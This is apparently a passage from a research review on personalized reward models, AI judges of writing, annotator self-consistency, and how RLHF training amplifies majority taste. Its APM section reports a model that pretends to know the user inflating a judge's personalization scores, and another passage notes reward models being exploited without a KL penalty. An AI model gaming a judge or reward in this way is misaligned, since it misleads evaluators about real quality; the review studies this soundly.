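The third step repeats the first with the profile in the prompt. SynthesizeMe again keeps the examples that best predict the user's held-back choices. The finished prompt contains the profile and these examples.

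The checks are weak for a user with few choices. A correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation is right, because a random guess is right half the time. Choosing the best of ten sets helps little when there are few choices to test them on. With three held-back choices, a set that leads to random guesses gets all three right one time in eight, and at least one of ten such sets does so 74% of the time. A profile can therefore be the result of luck, although this doesn't inflate the published accuracy, which comes from separate choices.

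### Results on real users

Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. The choices came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and 723 participants in PRISM. Every user had at least five pairs, and the researchers set aside half of each group for testing. They kept only requests that GPT-4o-mini classified as suitable for personalization and pairs on which five AI judges disagreed a lot.

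The table shows the share of choices predicted correctly by systems built on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Judge with demographic details | not available | 53.9% |
| Judge with running notes on the user | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe's profile only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe's examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
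| Judge with profile and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, same score for everyone | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same kind of reward model with the profile | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The margins of error are about four to five points on Chatbot Arena and one to two on PRISM. The 4.4-point gain in the abstract is SynthesizeMe's gain over the running notes, which imitate ChatGPT's memory feature. Its gain over a judge given no information about the user is 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM.

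With this model, all of the gain comes from the examples, so SynthesizeMe seems better at choosing past decisions for a prompt than at describing a person. Profiles did better with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B when the 70B model had tuned the instructions for writing them, raising accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.0% on PRISM.

The profiles may be too general to distinguish people well. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot, and Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each profile strongly matched the user's statement. Profiles from the 70B model matched their own user's statement 56% of the time and a random user's about 46–47% of the time.

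The ordinary reward model's result is harder to reconcile with the case for personalization. It was trained on about 23,000 choices from Chatbot Arena or 43,500 from PRISM, and it gave a response the same score for every user. It still beat every personalized judge and the earlier personalized reward models. On PRISM, variational preference learning scored 58% with the two smaller Llama models, while ordinary reward models of the same sizes scored 62% and 64%. Adding SynthesizeMe's prompts to the ordinary reward model helped in three of six comparisons, always by less than the margin of error.

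Part of this gap may come from the test's design. The ordinary reward model had more data because it could also learn from users who had made too few choices for personalization. Selecting pairs on which AI judges disagree also tends to push an uninformed judge's accuracy toward 50%. Even so, learning what these users liked in general added 15 points to the judge's score on Chatbot Arena, while SynthesizeMe's information about the individual added five.

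A better judge can also matter more than information about the user. On Chatbot Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.1% without information about the user and 66.4% with SynthesizeMe. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini on the public Chatbot Arena data. On PRISM, SynthesizeMe raised Gemini's score from 56.5% to 57.8%. Across seven models from three other families, SynthesizeMe helped in 12 of 14 tests.

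### An author's style and a reader's taste

A person's own writing might make up for a shortage of choices. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that needs only one sample of that writing. The model reasons about how closely two new texts match the sample, then scores both. They trained it first on a larger model's written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for giving the correct text the higher score.

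The correct text was either another piece by the same author or a copy of the author's text with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The incorrect one came from a different author or a language model. On authors absent from its training data, the 7-billion-parameter version of PersRM-R1 was right 92–95% of the time, compared with 72–78% for the model it started from. Llama 3.1 70B scored about 94% without special training. Giving PersRM-R1 three samples instead of one added at most half a percentage point.

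These tasks test whether a model recognizes an author's style, not whether it knows a reader's taste, because nobody in the data chose which of two texts they liked. A lawyer who writes long, careful emails may enjoy terse crime novels. PersRM-R1 could help check whether a drafted email sounds like its sender, but its accuracy on these tasks doesn't show that it could pick a book the sender would enjoy.

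The test also covers only six authors, who wrote news articles, emails, essays and similar texts. News articles can reveal their author through subject as well as style. Subject matter probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, since the model also scored 92% on kinds of writing it had not seen in training, such as blogs and chat logs.

### Story profiles from real reviews

*StoryLens* starts from real readers' reviews, not their choices between stories. The researchers collected Goodreads reviews by 780 people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the reviews into profiles covering plot, characters, language, setting and theme. The researchers then generated twice as many synthetic profiles from these. For each chapter of a novel, Gemini wrote five versions for different profiles, and a model ranked the versions by how well they suited each profile.

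The StoryLens reward model reads a profile and a chapter together and produces a score s. For each pair, training reduces

loss = log(1 + e^−(s_winner − s_loser))

This is the same Bradley–Terry objective that ordinary reward models use, except that each score depends on the profile. The model picked the higher-ranked version in 86% of pairs. Its accuracy was 96% when the versions were far apart in the ranking and 77% when they were close. A variant that processed the profile and the chapter separately was right only 73% of the time. Whether a text suits a reader may therefore depend on details that are lost when the profile and the text are summarized separately.

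None of the 780 reviewers judged a rewritten chapter, so the 86% measures agreement with a model's ranking. Ten human annotators agreed with 81% of the rankings they examined, and the reward model's verdicts correlated at 0.89 with the majority vote of three annotators on 40 pairs. But these annotators judged whether a chapter suited someone else's profile.

The researchers also used the reward model to train a writing model. It won 84% of its comparisons with five other systems, but the same reward model judged those comparisons. A separate evaluator, PerSE, scored it 7.78, against 7.37–7.68 for the other five.

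In a pilot study with ten people and eight books, adapting only the style to readers' profiles raised their satisfaction from 3.43 to 3.51. Also adding details about scenes, emotions and characters raised it to 4.27. Many readers might have liked the richer versions whatever their profile, so some of the benefit may not come from personalization.

### Choices by invented editors

Bayesian pairwise merging, the method in *The Missing Coefficients*, uses each reader's personal weights to predict their choices and to build a writing model for them. For stories, the researchers trained 16 copies of a small language model, each to do well on one quality. A reader's choices determine how much of each copy goes into that reader's model.

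The method scores both stories in a pair on all 16 qualities and calculates the differences, d, scaled so that the largest is 1 or −1. It then assumes that

probability that the reader picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d/τ))

Here w·d is the weighted sum of the differences, the weights are positive and add up to one, and τ describes how random the choices are. Before the reader makes any choices, the method treats all 16 qualities as equally important on average. Bayes' rule then gives more probability to weights that make the reader's choices more likely. The method mixes the 16 copies using the average of the plausible weights, so it needs no further model training for a new reader.

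To test this, the researchers had Qwen3.5-27B play seven invented people, including a magazine editor and a picture-book editor. In each role, the same model supplied the choices and later judged the new stories. The table shows how often it preferred the story from Bayesian pairwise merging, excluding ties.

| Compared with | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| An equal mix of the 16 copies | 64% | 76% |
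| An equal mix plus written rules inferred from the choices | 44% | 53% |
| A model trained directly on the persona's choices | 36% | 49% |

Personal weights therefore produced stories that the simulated readers liked better than stories produced with equal weights. But after 100 choices, they usually preferred stories from a model guided by written rules or trained directly on their choices. Written rules may have an unfair advantage because each simulated reader is a written description. A real reader's taste may be harder to put into words.

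In the only human check, one of the researchers played each of the two editors in turn, and the choices made in each role favored that editor's model. This shows that the method can respond to a person's choices, but the researcher was following a description rather than expressing their own taste.

### How many choices a new reader must supply

A personalized reward model has no evidence of a new reader's taste until the reader provides some. Recommendation systems also have this problem, known as the *cold-start problem*. The learning curve for SynthesizeMe gives a rough idea of how large the problem is for AI judges.

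Between 2 and 15 choices, each extra choice from a user raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on Chatbot Arena by almost 0.8 points. A new user who supplies five choices can expect about 57% accuracy, just above the 56.7% the judge scored without information about the user. Ten choices would give about 61%, and fifteen about 65%. The ordinary reward model scored 71.5% without any choices from that user. If the personalized judge kept improving at the same rate, it would need about 23 choices to match that score.

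That figure is a straight-line projection beyond the range that Ryan and colleagues tested, and learning curves usually flatten. The points on the curve also come from different groups, because only users who had made enough choices could be included at the higher end. A developer can largely avoid the early loss by starting with an ordinary reward model and adding personal information later, but this addition has shown little benefit so far.

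Stories take more effort to compare than short chatbot answers. The simulated editors benefited a little from ten choices, but the larger gains came after 100 and 500. At the pace of Chung and colleagues' readers, who compared very short texts, 500 choices would take 10 to 25 hours. A real reader would probably need longer, because *The Missing Coefficients* counts only choices that weren't ties and stayed the same when the stories swapped places.

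The method's estimates of uncertainty also suggest that a few choices reveal little about which qualities a reader values. In simulations, the ranges of plausible weights were about as wide after 10 or 25 choices as before any choices. A model can still start to write more to the reader's taste before anyone can say with confidence what those qualities are.

### A benchmark based on written rubrics

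Some benchmarks avoid the need for many choices by stating what each user wants. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, assembled 2,830 questions on the arts, lifestyle and society, one per user, each with a rubric listing what the user wanted the answer to address. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric, which is the correct choice, and another written to avoid it.

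Gemini 3 Flash itself had the best score in any of the three subject areas, 75.9%. Ma and colleagues present this as evidence that reward models struggle with personal preferences, but they gave the models no information about the user. Without that information, a model should score about 50% if the answers differed only in how well they suited that user. The score therefore shows how much the rubrics overlap with what people want in general, as the researchers acknowledge.

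The paper claims that the two answers differ only in how well they meet the personal rubric. But annotators also rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower, on a five-point scale, for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The models may succeed partly by detecting this difference in quality.

Current models follow stated criteria well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98–99% when it could read the rubric. Inferring the criteria from a user's history was harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt lowered accuracy, while a separate model trained to predict the rubric from the history usually restored accuracy to its original level or raised it higher.

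Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score well on their benchmark are useful for training. They trained a small language model with each of six reward models and compared the results with the benchmark's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.37, higher than for the two datasets in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, but six models are too few to distinguish this from chance. The least accurate reward model, at 49–59%, produced the second-best trained model. The researchers used no KL penalty, so the results may also reflect how easily each reward model could be exploited.

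### Judges that reward the appearance of personalization

An AI judge can also mistake a familiar tone for knowledge of the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, had Qwen3.5-27B answer 100 requests normally, then again while pretending to know the user well, with no information about the user either time. An AI judge's average rating of how personalized the answers were rose from 1.90 to 8.89 on a scale from 1 to 10, while its rating of their general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46.

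Giving the judge a user description to check against reduced the problem but didn't remove it. With one kind of description, pretending to know the user still more than doubled the score, although only to 1.78. A study that relies on such ratings could report successful personalization when a model has learned nothing about its users.

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM), to prevent this. They describe simulated users by ten traits in their writing, such as enthusiasm, and describe answers by ten qualities, such as persuasiveness. A random table, C, links the two:

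user's preferences = C × user's traits

Enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in another. An AI judge rates how strongly an answer shows each quality, and the benchmark adds or subtracts these ratings according to the user's preferences. Since each quality is equally likely to count for or against an answer, the judge's general bias toward some qualities cancels out across runs. On average, a model that ignores the user therefore scores zero and wins half of its comparisons, though it may do better in a single run purely by luck.

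The most successful method used a classifier to predict, from a user's past requests, one quality that answers should show or avoid. Qwen3.5-27B then wrote answers with that prediction as an instruction. Excluding ties, these answers beat unpersonalized ones 64% of the time, compared with 74% when the model was given the user's strongest preference. Two methods that looked up similar users won about 54% of the time.

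The APM results also show how data from earlier users can ease the cold-start problem. The classifier learned from 4,000 simulated users and their ratings, so a new user didn't have to rate anything. The method won 60% of the time with one request from a new user and 69% with four. With only 500 training users and two requests from each new user, it won 55% of the time.

APM tests written answers rather than reward models, and all its users are simulated. It also assigns preferences at random, which removes correlations that may exist among real people. For example, people who write enthusiastically may tend to like enthusiastic answers. If so, a system that used this correlation would serve them better but would score no higher on APM.

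## Whether readers' disagreement is noise or stable taste

A reader who votes against the majority may have different taste or may have chosen carelessly. No judge could have predicted a careless vote, so a consensus judge does no worse by ignoring it. But if the reader would vote the same way next month, the consensus judge is systematically wrong about that reader. A single vote from each reader can't show which explanation is right, so researchers have to ask the same readers again.

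### Asking the same reader twice

The direct way to test whether disagreement is noise or stable taste is to give readers the same pair again, after enough time to forget their first answer. The share of choices that stay the same is the repeat rate, and the meaning of a judge's score depends on it.

Suppose a judge predicts 65% of a reader's choices between pairs of stories, and the reader repeats only 80% of those choices on a second reading. Even a judge that always picked the story the reader was more likely to choose would score between 80% and 89%. The ceiling is 80% if the reader is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest, and 89% if the reader has a favorite in every pair and picks it 89% of the time. The 65% judge therefore does 15 points better than guessing, out of a possible 30 to 39. If the reader repeated only 60% of the choices, the ceiling would be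 between 60% and 72%, and 65% could be close to the best possible score.

The repeat rate, R, also has to exceed the rate at which two different readers agree, P. If the two are equal, all readers have the same leanings and their disagreements are noise. For two-way choices,

personal share of consistent preference = (R − P) / (R − ½)

Chung and colleagues' literary readers agreed with one another about 57% of the time. If each reader would repeat 80% of their own choices when asked again, about three-quarters of their consistent preferences would be personal rather than shared, but if they would repeat only 57%, none would be.

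Retesting readers can give a misleading picture of how stable their taste is. Readers who remember their first answer look more consistent than they are, and a real change in taste can look like carelessness. Someone who always picks the first text will also seem to have stable taste unless the researchers swap the order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a design that deals with most of these problems. Annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then saw some of the pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Their ratings were highly stable, but they were rating similarity rather than preference.

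Readers can also be consistent in ways that don't reflect taste. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators were consistent in how readily they answered "neutral", which doesn't show what they like.

### Repeat judgments of text

Language researchers seldom measure how well annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported it. More than half of those were about machine translation.

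The researchers then ran the test on four labeling tasks, choosing texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Sixteen American crowd workers labeled 50 texts per task and labeled them again two weeks later.

| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
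| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People changed about a quarter of their answers when asked again. Individual workers repeated their own answers between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so no one was especially reliable. Most of the disagreement between people on offensiveness therefore looks like inconsistency. By the formula above, personal standards account for about a quarter of the consistent part of those labels. This estimate is rough because it assumes "offensive" and "not offensive" were about equally common.

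The gap between the two columns is largest for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is supposed to be a matter of logic. Apparently people can also differ consistently in how they understand a rule. If annotators repeat their own answers more often than they agree with each other, something about them is stable, but it is not necessarily taste.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two agreement rates to sort texts by type. If people disagreed with each other but not with themselves, the text would be subjective. If they also disagreed with themselves, it would be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers labeled each text subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates. But the two researchers barely agreed on the labels for some tasks, with a kappa of 0.02 on one, so this result is weak evidence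 against the idea.

Second judgments can also differ systematically from first ones. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective the writing was. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second scores correlated with their own first scores. The two must have become more careful or moved toward a common standard. Part of the improvement in agreement is probably an artifact, because the 250 texts included some on which the annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second try.

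In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert divided the myths in mostly the same places but named the segments differently. The two sets of names followed similar sequences, starting one step apart. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one reader, but it means that a repeat test can count a patterned change as noise.

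None of these people were saying which text they liked better. The best evidence on repeated judgments of liking comes from psychologists who study beauty.

### Shared and private taste

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, introduced a way to divide taste into shared and private parts. He argued that experts who claimed people largely share one standard of facial beauty had misread a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. Alpha measures how reliable a group's average rating is, so it rises with the size of the group even if its members agree only slightly.

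His method needs every person to rate every item twice. A statistical model then splits the variation in the ratings into parts. One part belongs to the items, because some get higher ratings from everyone, and this is shared taste. Another belongs to particular combinations of person and item, where someone likes an item more or less than their own general level and the item's popularity would predict. If that deviation comes back in the second session, it is private taste. If it doesn't, it is noise. A further part reflects how generous each person's ratings are overall, like the strictness of Hirota and colleagues' business experts. The private share is

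private share = private part / (private part + shared part)

In three experiments on faces, Hönekopp found that shared and private taste mattered about equally.

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the method to abstract art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students, rated 100 little-known abstract paintings and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, then rated them again a week later. The table shows the results for the half who rated by their own taste.

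| | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste, share of all variation | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| General generosity of the rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| Private share of taste | 74% | 36% |
| *Converted to choices between two items:* | | |
| Two people agree | 56% | 67% |
| Same person agrees a week later | 76% | 79% |
| Best score for a consensus judge | 64% | 75% |
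| Best score for a judge that knows the person | 83% | 85% |

The last four rows aren't in the paper. They are based on the assumptions that the parts follow bell curves and that a person picks whichever item they would rate higher at that moment.

For abstract paintings, a perfect consensus judge would match 64% of individual choices, and a perfect personal judge would match 83%. The personal judge misses the other 17% because of noise. The 19-point difference between the judges is stable taste that no consensus judge can capture. For faces, the difference is only 10 points.

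The paintings also show how alpha misleads. Any two women's ratings correlated at only about 0.2, yet alpha was 0.92. Someone who saw only the alpha would conclude that taste in abstract art is nearly universal.

The other half of the women rated the items as they thought people in general would. The private share fell only from 74% to 68% for paintings and from 36% to 27% for faces. So telling annotators to set their own taste aside may do little where no common standard exists, since each may then apply a private idea of what the public likes.

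The private share also depends on which items the researchers choose. Hönekopp warned that similar items make private taste look larger, because there is little for people to agree about, and Leder and colleagues deliberately picked paintings that varied in appeal. Two competent drafts by the same language model are very similar, so readers choosing between them might show a high private share even if they would all prefer either draft to a bad one.

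*Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* also reports that individual differences commonly explain at least half of the variation in aesthetic judgments. But the balance between shared and individual taste varies a lot between kinds of content and is hard to predict. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, had 62 people rate recordings of 22 singers in two sessions. They predicted that listeners would agree least about opera, the most specialized style, but listeners agreed more about opera than about pop.

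Their review of earlier work also shows that individual tastes can differ widely even when average ratings are reliable. In a study of pop singing, listeners agreed very little (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16), but the average ratings from a German and an American group were highly correlated. A judge trained to predict either group's average would have predicted the other group's average well and most individual listeners badly.

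*Individual Ratings of Vividness Predict Aesthetic Appeal in Poetry* (Belfi, Vessel and Starr, 2017) found that people who read haiku and sonnets online disagreed strongly about which poems were appealing, but mostly agreed about whether a poem's emotional tone was positive or negative. This suggests that readers noticed similar things and valued them differently, though disagreement by itself doesn't show that their tastes would last.

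Researchers could easily add a test on stories to existing studies. If sixty readers each judged 20 pairs a second time, the group's repeat rate would have a standard error of between one and two percentage points, small enough to distinguish 80% from 57%. One reader's repeat rate would have a standard error of about nine points, so researchers could estimate how stable readers' tastes are in general but not identify which readers have stable tastes.

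### Profiles of readers

Without repeat judgments, researchers can still look for patterns in what each reader prefers. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI fiction to human writing while others find the opposite. They suspected that the studies had recruited different kinds of readers.

One study combined five public datasets with 1,471 texts and 101 readers. The readers were 68 business students, ten crowd workers, ten creative writing students, and two groups of six and seven literary experts. Each group had read different texts. The business students preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons, the writing students in 23%, and the two expert groups in 13% and 2%.

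Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, readability, variety of themes and how much the emotional tone changes. They converted each reader's ratings into pairs of texts in which one was preferred. For each reader, they then trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the preferred text from the differences in features. They grouped readers by how much each feature contributed to the predictions and found two profiles.

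One group consisted mostly of business students and crowd workers, and its most important features included sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The other consisted mostly of experts, and themes, rhetorical variety, sentence rhythm and emotional tone mattered more in that group. The writing students were split between the two.

Marco and colleagues take this as evidence of stable differences between readers, but differences between the texts could also explain it. The experts in one group compared *New Yorker* stories with stories by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, and nearly always preferred the human ones. Any feature that separates those two kinds of story will predict their choices. A crowd worker who also preferred the *New Yorker* stories would get the same profile as the experts, whatever their reason. To tell whether the readers or the texts account for the differences, a study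 would need students and experts to judge the same stories.

The profiles also leave out the direction of a preference. Sentence length is important in the models of both a reader who loves long sentences and one who hates them, so two people with opposite tastes can land in the same group. The researchers infer the direction from the average features of the texts each group favored.

One of those features, vocabulary variety, looks faulty. Marco and colleagues report that the business students favored texts with a more varied vocabulary, based on average scores of −239 for the AI synopses and −646 for the human ones. But their formula divides the number of words in a text by another count, so the scores can't be negative.

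*The Reader is the Metric* gives good evidence that groups of readers reach opposite verdicts on AI fiction when they read different texts, but much weaker evidence about why. It can't show whether any one reader's preferences would stay the same on a second reading.

### Same observations, different weights

Stable disagreement could arise even if everyone notices the same things in a text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgeProfile* using AI judges, which can answer far more questions than people can. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Twenty-one AI judges chose the better response overall in each pair, then compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The judges compared each attribute separately and with the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million queries.

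Two judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for two judges that picked the same winner. For example, 19 judges split 8–11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

Those percentages exclude two judges with a strong bias toward one position, and any comparison on which either judge changed its answer when the order of the responses changed. These exclusions probably raise agreement, though it was still 83.6% with all 21 judges included. When judges disagreed about the winner, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, below the average. In those cases they may have disagreed about the facts rather than about what matters.

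To measure what each judge cares about, Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicts the judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons, with one weight for each attribute. Weights fitted to different parts of the same judge's data were nearly the same, with reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99. Weights from different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average, and at 0.58 when every judge's model used the same attribute comparisons. A large part of the judges' disagreement is therefore systematic.

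This clearly shows that stable priorities can produce disagreement among AI judges. The human part of the study had seven raters and 23 cases. The researchers selected 21 of the cases because AI judges disagreed about them, and added two as controls. On the 21, the raters agreed about the overall winner 57.6% of the time and about attributes 92.8% of the time. The AI judges and Belfi and colleagues' poetry readers showed a similar pattern. But 23 choices are too few to estimate 87 weights, so the human data doesn't test whether people's weights are reproducible. The gap between the two agreement rates might also be smaller in a larger sample of ordinary cases.

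If people do work this way, a reward model that learns only each reader's weights could serve them well. Cao and colleagues tried something similar by fitting new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which raised the judges' average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a test on three datasets, most of the gain came with the first 128 to 256 labels. Those labels reflect each dataset's standard, and some come from AI models, so the result is weak evidence of how many choices one person would have to supply.

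### Personal rankings from a few dozen votes

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of the 115 users in a public Chatbot Arena dataset who had voted at least 25 times. It then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes, leaving out chatbots that the user had never judged.

Gârbacea and colleagues made the rankings with two methods, Elo and Bradley–Terry. Elo starts every chatbot at the same rating and adjusts the ratings a little after each vote, while Bradley–Terry fits all of a user's votes at once. The correlation between personal and overall rankings averaged 0.43 under Elo but only 0.04 under Bradley–Terry, where 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. The researchers conclude that an overall leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

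Both figures come from the same votes by the same users, so taste can't explain the difference between them. A user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes, and with few votes they stay close to the common starting value, which favors no chatbot. This counts against Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that the Elo figure is too high because Elo smooths personal ratings toward the overall ranking. If users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo correlation would be near zero too.

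The Bradley–Terry figure more likely reflects the method failing on too little data. For example, a chatbot that wins its only two comparisons has no finite best-fitting strength, so the ranking depends on how the software handles such cases.

Even the correlation of 0.43 is weak evidence that users' tastes differ. Users averaged 59 queries each, so if each query led to one vote, a typical chatbot appeared about six times per user. At the minimum of 25 votes, it appeared two or three times. Suppose all users had the same taste, and a chatbot one standard deviation better than average beat an average one two times in three. A ranking from 59 votes would then correlate with the true ranking at only about 0.6, and one from 25 votes at about 0.45. Ties would lower both correlations. These estimates are rough and depend on how far apart the chatbots really are, but they suggest that identical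 tastes would produce a correlation not far above the observed 0.43.

The users also wrote their own questions, so someone who asks mostly about code may rank chatbots differently from someone who asks for poems, even if the two would judge every answer the same way.

Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and style of a user's questions helped predict that user's ratings. Their model's error was 35% lower than always guessing the average for Elo ratings, and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry ratings. However, they measured this on 18 users and chose the model's design for its accuracy on those same users.

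A researcher could run a version of the repeat test on the existing votes by splitting each user's votes at random into two halves, ranking the chatbots from each half, and comparing the two rankings. If a user's two rankings match each other no better than they match a ranking from half of another user's votes, they show no detectable personal preference. The least active users would have only a dozen votes in each half, so many individual comparisons would be too noisy to interpret, but the average over the 115 users could still show whether the rankings reflect personal preferences.

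## How training on a consensus judge could remove minority tastes

A reader with a minority taste can ignore a consensus judge that only predicts choices, but if a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, those verdicts affect what that reader gets to read. Suppose six readers in ten consistently prefer plain prose and the other four prefer ornate prose. The model may then seldom write ornate prose unless asked (a *loss by default*), or write it badly or not at all even when asked (a *loss on request*). The judge may also rank ornate texts below plain ones whenever it compares them (a *loss in ranking*).

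A reader can undo a loss by default with one sentence of instructions, but not a loss on request. A loss in ranking can happen without any training. Suppose a model writes ornate prose 40% of the time, and a website generates four drafts and shows only the one the judge ranks highest. If the judge always ranks plain prose above ornate prose, the reader sees an ornate draft only when all four are ornate, which happens less than 3% of the time.

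### How 60% becomes 98%

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive how large the loss by default should be. They analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a model against a reward model. The training looks for the model with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

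The KL divergence is zero if the trained model gives every text the same probability as the starting model did, and it grows as the two move apart. The best solution multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the text's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For two texts, A and B, the rescaling cancels out:

odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

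If a share p of readers prefers A, the Bradley–Terry model makes the difference in rewards equal to the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Putting this into the formula gives

odds of A over B = starting odds × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

With a 60–40 split in favor of A, the vote odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 1 the formula leaves them unchanged, so a model that started with equal odds writes A 60% of the time after training. At β = 0.5 the formula squares the vote odds to 2.25 to 1, and the model writes A 69% of the time. At β = 0.1 it raises them to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model writes A for other splits.

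| Readers who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. Skipping the reward model doesn't help, because direct preference optimization (DPO), the most common way to train directly on chosen and rejected texts, has the same best solution.

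The formula also works for whole styles if all plain texts earn one reward and all ornate texts earn another. But it describes the end point of perfect training, and real training usually stops earlier. The formula also assumes that rewards keep the Bradley–Terry scale. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Whether the amplification harms anyone depends on why readers disagree. If every reader picks plain prose six times in ten, a model that writes it 98% of the time gives everyone what they usually choose. Slocum and colleagues accept this point, noting that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset they used and that much of this may be random error, which favoring the majority would reduce. But the formula gives the same result if four readers in ten have a stable taste for ornate prose, and those readers would then rarely get what they prefer.

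### When 60–40 becomes 100–0

The table assumes the reward model learns from the actual split. If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority label, or asks a consensus judge for a single verdict, the 60–40 split enters the data as 100–0. The Bradley–Terry model then has no finite best fit, since a larger gap between the rewards always fits better. In practice, developers stop training early or penalize large rewards, so the size of the gap depends little on how readers voted.

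Suppose the reward gap ends up as large as a 99–1 vote would produce. Then even at β = 1, where training on the real votes would have kept the split at 60–40, the trained model writes plain prose 99% of the time.

Small panels of human readers unintentionally reduce this effect. If three random readers judge each pair and 60% of the public prefers plain prose, the majority label favors plain prose in about 65% of pairs. With 25 readers per pair, the figure rises to about 85%, and a perfect consensus judge picks plain prose every time. So the more accurately a judge predicts the majority, the less often the minority's preference appears in the training data.

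### The starting model's own bias

The starting odds in the formula, which come from the model before training, also affect the result. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that these odds can make the trained model misrepresent readers even when β = 1 and the reward model captures their preferences perfectly.

If the starting model writes plain prose 99 times in 100, training it on a 60–40 vote for plain prose at β = 1 makes it write plain prose 99.3% of the time. If the starting model writes ornate prose 99 times in 100, the same training yields plain prose only 1.5% of the time, so the majority's taste is the one that nearly disappears. Lowering β to 0.1 raises that 1.5% to 37%, but it also amplifies the majority's preference on every other pair. No single β corrects both errors for all pairs.

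Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. If the starting model has zero probability of writing a certain text, the trained model does too, however many readers prefer that text. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't solve the problem. Stopping training early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the training target is itself biased.

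A model can collapse onto one of two particular texts and still produce writing like the other. Xiao and colleagues found that their starting models often gave one answer in a pair almost all the probability, and they suspect that differences in length are a cause. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or word pieces), so any one long text is very improbable, but there are far more possible long texts than short ones. If one short answer has a probability of 1% and each of a million long answers has a probability of one in two million, the short answer is 20,000 times as likely as any single long one, yet the model gives a long answer half the time.

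### Changing the penalty

To make the trained model reproduce the readers' split, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a *preference matching* term. Training then maximizes the average of

reward − log(probability of the text)

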